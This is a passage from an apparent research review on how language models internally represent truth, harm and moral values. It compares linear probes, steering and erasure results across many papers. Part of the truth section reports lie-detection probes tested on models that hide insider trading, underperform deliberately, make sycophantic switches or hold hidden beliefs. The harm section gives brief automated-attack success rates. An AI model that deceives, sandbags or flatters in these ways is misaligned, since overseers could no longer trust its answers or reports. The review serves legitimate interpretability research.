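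### One direction, and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each of their main datasets contains one kind of statement, such as where a city is, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. In the two larger models, principal component analysis (PCA) of a single dataset separated most true statements from most false ones, even though PCA doesn't use the labels. Probes trained only on number comparisons also classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

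True text also tends to be probable text, so the probes might have been measuring probability. Negated statements help to distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, even though France makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes must have detected more than probability.

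Marks and Tegmark's steering results are less clear-cut. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the truth direction from the city statements moved the verdict on false translations 77% of the way to the verdict on true ones, and adding the direction for likely text moved it 70%. Truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95 on those translations, so the two can barely be distinguished with this test. They also acknowledge that they could not separate whether a statement is true from whether it is "commonly believed", because all their statements were uncontroversial.

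The single direction was unreliable on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that earlier truth probes fail on negated statements, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss at roughly 20% of accuracy. Marks and Tegmark found the same problem. At one layer, the direction that separated true from false city statements was at right angles to the one that did so for their negations. They suggest that the probe mixes two features, truth and close association. "Beijing is in China" scores high on both. "Beijing is not in China" is false but still associates Beijing with China. Training a probe only on statements without "not" does not favor one feature over the other.

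Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler worked this into a two-dimensional account in *Truth is Universal* (2024). On their account, the step from a false statement to a true one has a part $g$ that stays the same with or without "not", and a part $p$ that changes sign:

$$t_{\text{affirmative}} = g + p, \qquad t_{\text{negated}} = g - p .$$

If $g$ and $p$ are at right angles, the cosine between the two truth directions is

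$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert p\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert p\rVert^2} .$$

When $p$ is longer than $g$, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks false negated statements above true ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine was −0.415, so by the formula $p$ is about 1.6 times as long as $g$.

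Truth therefore takes up two dimensions in this model, but $g$ alone still distinguishes true statements from false ones, with or without "not". In Vicidomini's test, it scored 0.954 on the negated statements. A researcher can find $g$ simply by training on both kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional subspace in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. Their classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

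### Counting the dimensions

Most of the later counts are also small, but each has a complication. Cho and colleagues gave each model prewritten correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around popular misconceptions. A linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B. Probes did best with 2 to 8 dimensions, but a single direction came within 0.07 of the best score in all 11 models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 0.927, compared with a best of 0.951.

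The bound of five on the causal rank comes from 5 of the 11 models. Swaps worked best with five dimensions in GPT-2, one in GPT-2-Large and three in each of the others. These numbers are where a score peaked, rather than the fewest dimensions that pass a fixed threshold, so fewer might do almost as well.

Cho and colleagues also found that, inside the low-dimensional subspace, they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones simply by checking whether an activation was closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones. More elaborate classifiers scored within 0.02 of a linear probe, and giving each class two or three averages instead of one made the results worse by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Within this dataset, there is no sign that correct answers form separate clusters, each with its own direction. The simplicity of the rule also explains why 25 labels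 got a GPT-2 probe most of the way to its full score, since an average can be estimated from few examples.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a single axis cannot capture how models represent truth, because some statements are neither true nor false to the model. They wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and added them to true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For each of 16 models, they trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to do the same for false statements. They reasoned that the two probes would point in opposite directions if falsity were just the reverse of truth.

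Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not encode truth and falsity as simple opposites. The *effective rank* of a pair of directions is 1 if both lie on one line and 2 if they are at right angles. For the directions of truth and falsity, it was 1.73 with a standard classifier and 1.93 with the probe that the two researchers designed, which searches every token of the statement for the signal.

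This conclusion does not follow, because the design can produce the same result in a model where truth and falsity are perfect opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about invented things at (0, 1), where the second number measures only whether a name is unfamiliar. The probe for "true" has to separate true statements from both other groups, and the widest-margin direction for this is (1, −1). For "false" it is (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the effective rank is 2. The experiment does show that statements about invented things do not simply lie halfway between true and false ones. This matters for building detectors, because ordinary two-way probes often classified such statements as true or false with high confidence.

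*Trilemma* also gives some causal support to the two-dimensional account of negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered the models just before the word that decides whether a statement is true, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word. The normalised effect was 0.41 for the probe from Bürger and colleagues, 0.44 for the new "true" probe, and 0.16 for the plain difference in means.

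*From Directions to Cones* also found up to five truth directions, in tests of five Qwen and Gemma models. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements. The paper then searched for up to five directions at right angles to each other, each meant to turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed. In the three largest models, random positive mixtures of five such directions flipped 97 to 100% of the answers. In the smallest, Gemma-2-2B, mixtures of two directions flipped every answer, but mixtures of five flipped only 27%.

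This result doesn't show that truth has five dimensions, because steering cannot be used to count them. A direction that only makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" would also pass both tests without having anything to do with truth. *From Directions to Cones* reports that only the first of the five directions overlaps with the difference in means, as if the others were newly discovered facets. But the cosines for the others are around $10^{-9}$, which is zero apart from rounding error. Two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the zeros almost certainly come from how the search constructs its directions.

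Vicidomini asked how much of the truth signal a single direction misses in 14 small models from six families. Vicidomini took minimal pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted one sentence's activation at the full stop from the other's, and found the main axis of these differences. The table compares the AUROC of that axis with that of a full linear probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

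| Statements | Single axis | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs, a mix of these facts and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini concludes that representing truth takes more dimensions when the model has not learned the facts. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap grows only from 0.051 to 0.062 between the first two rows, and the sampling error on a single score is about 0.022. Vicidomini also states that, within each family of models, the gap is smaller for models that have learned more of the facts. The study's figures contradict this for two families. The Gemma model that could complete 36% of the facts had a gap of 0.098, while the one that could complete 34% had a gap of 0.007. The two Granite models completed 26% and 34%, with nearly equal gaps of 0.144 and 0.150.

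The gap jumps to 0.203 in the last row, which is much harder to dismiss. A single direction works poorly on mixed material, while a full probe can combine several directions. Vicidomini then fitted a separate direction for each of 33 relations, such as a country's official language or a product's manufacturer. The pattern of cosines between these directions was similar to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after a correction for noise. This looks like the cluster picture, in which directions differ by subject but relate to each other in a regular way.

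Two results from the same study give reason to be wary of findings that truth is one-dimensional. When Vicidomini left out the full stop and read the activation at the last word of the statement in six models, the average gap between the single axis and the full probe fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which made truth look one-dimensional. But the two statements in a pair end in different words, so the axis was partly picking up which word came last. In an earlier version of the experiment, a "general" truth direction fitted to eight relations together was almost identical (a cosine of 0.99) to the direction for one of them, the continent a place is on.

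### Carrying a direction to new questions

Cho and colleagues tested the direction from TruthfulQA on three other datasets: school science questions, commonsense questions, and claims to check against evidence. It barely worked in most models. They then trained on several datasets together and tested on one they had left out.

| Model | AUROC on the training dataset | On new datasets, after training on TruthfulQA | On a left-out dataset, after joint training |
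|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Joint training helped all five larger models a great deal but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are the smallest and the only ones not trained to follow instructions, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of instruction training.

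The recovery is good evidence for a shared direction, because the probe had no labels from the dataset it was tested on. It also suggests that the earlier probe failed because it may have learned to recognise misconceptions. TruthfulQA pairs popular misconceptions with their corrections, so a probe can succeed on it by recognising what a misconception looks like, which is little help with a science exam. Results on a fifth dataset, HaluEval, fit this explanation. The TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99.

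Azizian and colleagues got a more pessimistic result from a similar test. Each model wrote its own answers to questions from seven datasets, and another model judged whether each answer was correct. The probe had to predict that judgement from the activation at the end of the answer. Probes transferred well between three datasets of factual recall, but poorly to or from biology questions and mathematical problems. Probes trained on six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh. Even the best weighted sum of the other six probe directions did worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset itself.

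The two studies probably disagree partly because they gave their probes different tasks. Cho and colleagues supplied both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so a probe could not infer the label from the question's difficulty. When a model writes its own answers, a probe can do well by detecting the questions that the model tends to get wrong. Such a probe would transfer badly even if the model had a perfectly general representation of truth, because the signs of a hard sum have little in common with those of obscure trivia. Azizian and colleagues also chose subjects that differ more from each other. No experiment has yet varied the task and the choice of subjects separately on the same models.

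Much of Azizian and colleagues' evidence for separate truth directions is geometric. Most pairs of their probes had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares correctness directions from a science exam, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models, and finds no cosine above 0.31 and most below 0.17. But 0.5 is far from orthogonal in a space with 3,584 dimensions, where random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02. Ying and colleagues also found cosines near zero between probes that transferred almost perfectly, because thousands of dimensions with little variation add noise to the comparison. Failed transfer is therefore much better evidence for separate truth directions than a low cosine is.

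### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether one direction serves every kind of truth. They collected statements of five kinds:

| Kind | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
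| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

There are about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, half of them false. A language model wrote them, and Ying and colleagues removed the poor ones by hand. To stop a probe from relying on the word "not", they created the false statements in several ways, such as by changing a number or swapping a name. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing collection, each followed by a verdict on whether the action is wrong.

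In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind. The transfer is more informative than these high scores, because a probe trained only on definitions cannot learn a separate direction for fiction. Either the five kinds of truth share a component in the model, or some other feature correlates with truth in all five.

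The probes transferred to some existing tests of deception, including a simulated trader who hides insider trading and a model that deliberately underperforms. They were close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model switches to a supposed expert's answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident.

The single probe that did well on all of this material was trained on labeled examples of every kind of case in the test, unlike the joint probes of Cho and colleagues. Its success shows that one direction can separate all the cases, but not that anyone could have found that direction without examples of sycophancy.

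Ying and colleagues removed truth directions from the activations in stages to separate the general ones from the specific ones. They trained a probe on all the data together, removed its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had five general directions. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on insider trading. Next they removed directions that only some kinds of truth share: three for all kinds except the ethical, then six for definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Finally, they trained probes on each kind separately. These probes still worked well on their own kind of truth but were mostly near chance on the others.

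The procedure shows that specific directions exist alongside general ones. The researchers chose the numbers 5, 3 and 6, and as with any repeated erasure, these numbers don't measure how many dimensions truth has.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time and then retrained the probes. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, so none of them relied on what LEACE had removed. But each now transferred to only some kinds, and which ones depended on the kind erased. Neither account from the start of the report predicts this on its own. If all kinds of truth shared a single core, erasing one should have damaged all of them, and if their directions were fully separate, the probes would not have transferred in the first place.

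Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the *base models* they are built from. A base model has only learned to predict text, and *post-training* then turns it into an assistant. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Post-training therefore seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter more, but the evidence so far is only a correlation. In two pairs of Qwen models, the effect appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights, so it depends partly on the probe. Even the base models' score of 0.74 is weak, so post-training can't be the whole reason that factual probes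 miss sycophancy.

### Certainty, and what the user expects

A probe for correctness might only be measuring how certain the model is. The two are hard to distinguish on ordinary questions, because models tend to be more certain when they are right. Cho and colleagues compared their probes with several measures of certainty. One is the probability the model gives, when prompted, that an answer is true. Another, *semantic entropy*, measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. On three ordinary datasets, the model's own probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about as well as the activations did.

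On TruthfulQA, measures of certainty scored between 0.44 and 0.64 across four models, while probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The models were confident in the misconceptions, but their activations still distinguished misconceptions from correct answers. The probes were therefore measuring more than certainty, though it is less clear that they were measuring what the model represents as true. They had been trained on labelled misconceptions, an advantage the measures of certainty lacked, and they transferred poorly to other questions. A model trained on many articles debunking popular myths could represent a claim as a well-known myth without having any general representation of falsity.

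A true statement is also not always what the user expects to hear. Ying and colleagues put true and false statements after the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user expects falsehoods here, the researchers counted a false statement as honest and a true one as a lie. Many people would call a true statement here disobedient rather than dishonest, but the labels still help show what a probe tracks. A probe that tracks literal truth should score close to 0 under these labels, and one that tracks what the user expects should score close to 1. Factual probes scored about 0.55, so they did not reliably track either.

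The reverse test gave a clearer result. A probe trained on the "dishonest person" statements scored about 0.28 on plain statements. It tended to rate false statements as honest even where nobody had asked for falsehoods, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. A probe that had learned only this would have scored close to 0.

Lies that a model tells on request may also differ from lies instilled by training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes on 31 models prompted to lie and found that the probes worked better in more capable models. The probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the researchers had verified from the models' written reasoning. A direction that works on prompted lies may therefore depend partly on the instruction to lie.

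### One truth or many

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from results like these. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a single boundary between true and false may exist inside a model. According to Ying and colleagues, their probes lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data when trained on one dataset. The probes transferred well when trained on more than 40. Levinstein and Herrmann, and later Azizian and colleagues, take probes' failures to transfer as a sign that no universal truth direction exists.

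The failure on negated statements no longer supports the second camp. One direction works for statements with and without "not", and the early probes missed it because their training data contained only one kind of statement. Azizian and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because they trained on varied data and still saw large drops in performance. Their evidence is strongest for mathematics, where checking an answer requires calculation as well as recall. It is weaker for truth in general, because their probes predicted a model's own mistakes.

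Ying and colleagues propose that both camps are partly right. Their *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis* holds that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe picks up whichever mixture best fits its training data. This explains why probes trained on narrow data work only narrowly, and why a failed probe doesn't prove that no general direction exists. The staged erasure experiment directly supports the hypothesis, at least for the one model and the kinds of truth tested.

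The hypothesis can also fit any level of transfer. Good transfer counts as a sign of a general direction, poor transfer as a sign of a specific one, and anything in between as a sign of something in between. It would be easier to test if it predicted which new kinds of falsehood an existing probe will miss. Ying and colleagues can predict transfer very accurately from the geometry of two probes, but only after training one of them on labelled examples of the new kind. No one could have predicted from the probes' excellent transfer among definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics that they would be nearly useless against flattery.

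## How models represent harm

Studies of language models use "harm" to mean the harmfulness of a request, the model's refusal to answer, or the moral wrongness of an act. A request is harmful if answering it could help someone do damage. A model may answer a harmful request yet refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Keeping the extra change that a cashier handed over by mistake is morally wrong, but a chatbot has no reason to refuse a question about it. Whether harm looks compact depends on which of these a study measured and which harmless texts it used for comparison.

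### Harmful requests and refused requests

Researchers found a direction for refusal first. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless instructions. Later work, such as *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found that refusal spans several directions. Many people assumed that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness, since most requests a chat model refuses are harmful.

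In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations reflect whether a request is harmful at one token and whether the model will refuse it at a later one. The first is the last token of the user's instruction. The second is the last of a few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. At each position, they formed one group of activations from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which group the exceptions were closer to. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful group at the end of the instruction, but closer to the answered group at the last added token.

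Zhao and colleagues also ran a steering test in which they followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The refusal result is less informative than it seems, because "No" is also a way to refuse, so steering towards refusal could produce it whether or not the model represents the instruction as harmful. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers confirmed that they counted "No" as a refusal in this test.

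The result for harmfulness is more informative, but it may not hold in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* and changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 23%, but it fell to zero in a stricter version of the test that used random directions of the same strength as a control.

Reblitz-Richardson also found a cosine of only 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in activations that accompanies a refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer.

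Low cosines like these are weak evidence on their own, because they depend heavily on which tokens the directions come from. The 0.16 compares a harm direction from the end of the instruction with a refusal direction from a later token. When Reblitz-Richardson took both from the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, since the two sets of examples overlapped there. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted two directions to the same harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer, one using the last token and the other using the largest value of each activation entry over the whole prompt. The two directions were 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.29. The main evidence for separating harmfulness from refusal comes from harmful requests that models accept and harmless requests that they refuse, as in Zhao and colleagues'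 grouping test.

### Fifty-five probes and ten harmless prompts

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) asked whether different harms share a direction. They took 55 sub-concepts of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, with ten prompts for each. For each sub-concept, they trained a linear probe on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's attention layers instead of the residual stream. The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on held-out data.

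To count the dimensions that the probes span together, Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors and computed their effective dimensionality, apparently without centring, at a cut-off of 95%. The result was one dimension at every layer but the second-to-last. If the vectors are equally long and equally far apart, the first axis can hold 95% only when every pair has a cosine of about 0.95. The directions for weapons and for tax planning would then be almost identical. (Tax planning is one of the 55 "harms", presumably because some AI companies restrict personal financial advice.)

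All 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, from a general set of instructions called Alpaca. Each direction therefore contains a common part $D$, which separates the harm prompts as a group from those ten prompts, and a part $s$ of its own. If these parts are at right angles, the cosine between two directions is

$$c = \frac{\lVert D\rVert^2}{\lVert D\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2},$$

and a cosine of 0.95 means that $D$ is more than four times as long as $s$. A shared baseline alone gives unrelated concepts a cosine of only about 0.5, so it does not explain the whole result. But $D$ includes every difference between the two groups of prompts. Dangerous content is one such difference, and so are phrasing, length and the accidental features of ten prompts.

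*The Pain Axis* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of baseline can change the measured similarity between concepts. With the paper's usual method, the direction for pain had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for fear and 0.21 with the one for negative emotion. Building all the directions against one neutral baseline raised these to 0.58 and 0.77. A common baseline made from pooled control texts gave only 0.08 and 0.14, so a shared baseline distorts the cosines less when its texts resemble the concept texts in everything but the concept.

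Two checks by Shah and colleagues suggest that their probes learned one broad contrast. When they clustered the 55 weight vectors, the clusters matched the taxonomy's broader categories no better than chance, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.0003 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). They also found that the probes for weapons and data theft shared most of their highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

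Erasure results are no clearer. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, the average AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. When Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means in four other models, a new probe's average AUROC fell to 0.60. Llorente-Saguer concludes that harm is concentrated in one direction, but the LEACE theorem predicts such a drop for any yes-or-no concept, however many dimensions it occupies. Removing a trained probe's direction, as Shah and colleagues did, often has much less effect.

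Steering along the main axis of the 55 vectors raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 0.89 to as high as 1.00 and slightly lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. It also cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama from 0.94 to 0.50, but the same attack succeeded every time on Qwen2-7B with or without steering. The sign of an axis is arbitrary, so it isn't obvious whether steering strengthened or weakened the representation of harm. If the axis represents the harmfulness of the request, steering seems more likely to have strengthened it, since Zhao and colleagues found that steering towards harmfulness makes a model refuse.

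### Harmless twins

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the shared baseline. They gave each harmful prompt a harmless twin on a similar topic and in a similar form. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. They used 100 pairs for each of the 11 broad categories in the taxonomy behind Shah and colleagues' sub-concepts, and took the difference in means as that category's direction $v_c$. Another 100 pairs from all the categories gave a general harm direction $v_g$. Subtracting the general part from a category's direction leaves a residual:

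$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g ,$$

where $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one.

Steering with the residuals for hate and for adult content made all three models label more harmless instructions as harmful, which suggests that the general direction does not hold all of the harm. If it did, a residual would contain only a topic, such as malware, and steering with it would not change these labels. Four other categories had smaller effects, and malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had almost none. The order of the categories was nearly the same in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, so these effects are unlikely to be noise.

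The residuals also affected refusals differently from harm labels. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate raised the share of harmless instructions that the model labelled harmful by 61 percentage points, but led it to refuse only 1% of the harmless instructions. The residual for illegal activity raised the share labelled harmful by 5 points and led the model to refuse 7%.

For most of the residuals, adding one at a given layer also moved the activations at later layers towards the general harm direction, by more than adding a random direction did. The model may therefore compute part of its general harm signal from signals for specific harms. If so, harm would look more like a cluster at early layers and more like a core at later ones.

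The experiment doesn't show how large the core is. The general direction comes from a mixture of all the categories, so it is close to their average. Even 11 unrelated directions of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.30 with their average. The cosines between categories would be the most direct evidence of how much different harms share, but Park and colleagues do not report them.

*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* (Maruyama and Pace) compares categories of harm directly, at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B. Drugs, financial crime, other non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster, while privacy violations stayed apart. However, all seven categories used Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples, and the grouping was already visible before training began. An untrained model can't represent privacy, so at least some of the pattern must come from the words in the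 prompts.

### Harm and moral wrongness

Reblitz-Richardson compared harm with morality in general. The harm direction came from pairs of requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with managing them honestly. For morality, the study used several directions that separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones, and measured how much of the harm direction lies in the subspace they span. If $\hat h$ is the harm direction and $P$ projects onto the moral subspace, the measure is the length

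$$f = \lVert P\hat h\rVert .$$

$f$ is 1 if the harm direction lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to the subspace. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has, on average, $k/d$ of its squared length in any given $k$ dimensions, so the chance level for $f$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For six dimensions out of 4,096, this is about 0.038.

If the harm direction has length 1, the part of it inside the moral subspace has length 0.18 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.11 for "reasoning distills", smaller models trained on the output of larger reasoning models. The chance level is about 0.04 for both. Harm therefore overlaps with the moral subspace three to four times as much as a random direction would, but the overlap is still tiny. Reblitz-Richardson describes about 85% of the harm direction as lying outside the subspace, which understates the separation. The squared lengths of the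 parts inside and outside add up to 1, not the lengths themselves. The squares of 0.18 and 0.11 are 0.03 and 0.01, so 97 to 99% of the squared length lies outside.

Harm and morality overlap more in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson says that the harm direction there "captures a fraction 0.46 of the moral subspace", though this may not be the same measure. If it is, about 21% of the harm direction's squared length lies inside the moral subspace.

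Some of this separation may come from the method. The harm direction is computed from the last token of a request, while the moral directions are computed from averages over all the tokens of stories and statements. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions show that such choices can produce directions that are far apart even when the prompts are identical.

Swapping activations avoids part of this problem. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson copied only the part of one request's activation that lies in the leading dimensions of the moral subspace into the activation for a matched request that called for the opposite moral judgement. The table gives the effect on two scores as a share of the effect of a full swap. One score measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction, and the other uses a direction for approving or disapproving verdicts.

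| Moral dimensions swapped | Effect on the judgement score | Effect on the refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping the harm direction alone moved the refusal score by 33%, more than swapping all 16 moral dimensions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and very little else in the model's moral representation. The contrast between refusal and judgement is uncertain, though, because there were only 42 pairs of requests. The main estimate of the difference was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 39.

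The pattern also does not hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral content moved the refusal score about as much as the judgement score (85% and 79%), while harm alone moved the refusal score by 59%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. Refusal seems to be more closely tied to moral judgement in some models than in others, perhaps because of differences in their training.

### What the shared part represents

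Models' representations of different kinds of harmful request probably share a component, with further directions for particular kinds. The near-perfect single direction that Shah and colleagues found is much less believable, because their design would exaggerate any overlap. It is unclear whether the shared component represents harm or only resemblance to the requests that safety training teaches models to refuse.

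At least part of the component must exist before safety training. Llorente-Saguer compared base models with their chat versions in four families of small models and found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost equally well in both. In three families, the base model's direction worked almost as well on the chat model. In Gemma-3, training had turned the direction by 73 degrees. Refusal, by contrast, seems to develop mostly after pretraining. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.155 between the final refusal direction and its closest counterpart in the base model. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its representation of harmfulness.

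A harm probe that works on a base model may have learned the typical phrasing of safety datasets rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained harm probes that were at least 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these as harmless. When they also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.

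Maruyama and Pace's results suggest that models learn something beyond phrasing. Their directions had an AUROC of around 0.9 on ordinary test prompts even near the start of training, which must come from surface cues. On Wang and colleagues' harmful prompts and harmless rewrites with the same structure, the AUROC started near chance and tended to rise with training. To separate these prompts, the model had to learn differences in content, such as the difference between a bomb and bread. Still, it could have learned to represent dangerous subjects rather than harm.

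Harmless questions with alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process, test that distinction. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of them, while Llorente-Saguer's directions ranked harmful prompts above questions from the same set with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. Both results can hold because a probe can score these questions lower than harmful prompts but still above a threshold it learned from ordinary prompts. If this explains the results, the activations contain information about intent as well as vocabulary, although a simple detector may use it badly.

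The best-controlled study, by Park and colleagues, cannot fully separate harm from what safety training teaches models to refuse, because it kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the matching harmless one. For now, the shared component is best described as a resemblance to the requests in safety datasets. Most of those requests are harmful, so the component is a useful proxy for harm. A sharper test would compare harmful requests that safety datasets rarely include, such as a landlord asking for wording that will discourage tenants from requesting repairs, with harmless requests that the datasets do include, such as ordinary tax planning. If the component represents harm, the landlord's request should score higher.

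## How models represent moral and human values

Harm is only one kind of moral wrong. Many people also condemn acts that injure nobody, such as burning a flag, and they value things that have little to do with morality, such as pleasure or status. To study this wider range, researchers take a list of values from psychology, usually one of two, then fit a direction for each value and compare the directions.

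Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed Moral Foundations Theory, in which moral judgement draws on at least five innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They later added liberty. Each concern has a matching wrong, such as harm for care and betrayal for loyalty. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind people together. If models followed the theory, their directions for concerns in the same group would be closer to each other than to directions for concerns in the other group. Some psychologists reject the list and argue that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm.

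Shalom Schwartz's *theory of basic human values* covers motives in general. Its ten values are achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, tend to go together, and values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict. If a model's directions for these values matched the circle exactly, they would all lie in one plane, so the ten values would need only two dimensions.

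### Six moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026) fits one probe per moral foundation in three OLMo models. Each foundation has 40 pairs of sentences, 32 of which are used for training. Each pair contains a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

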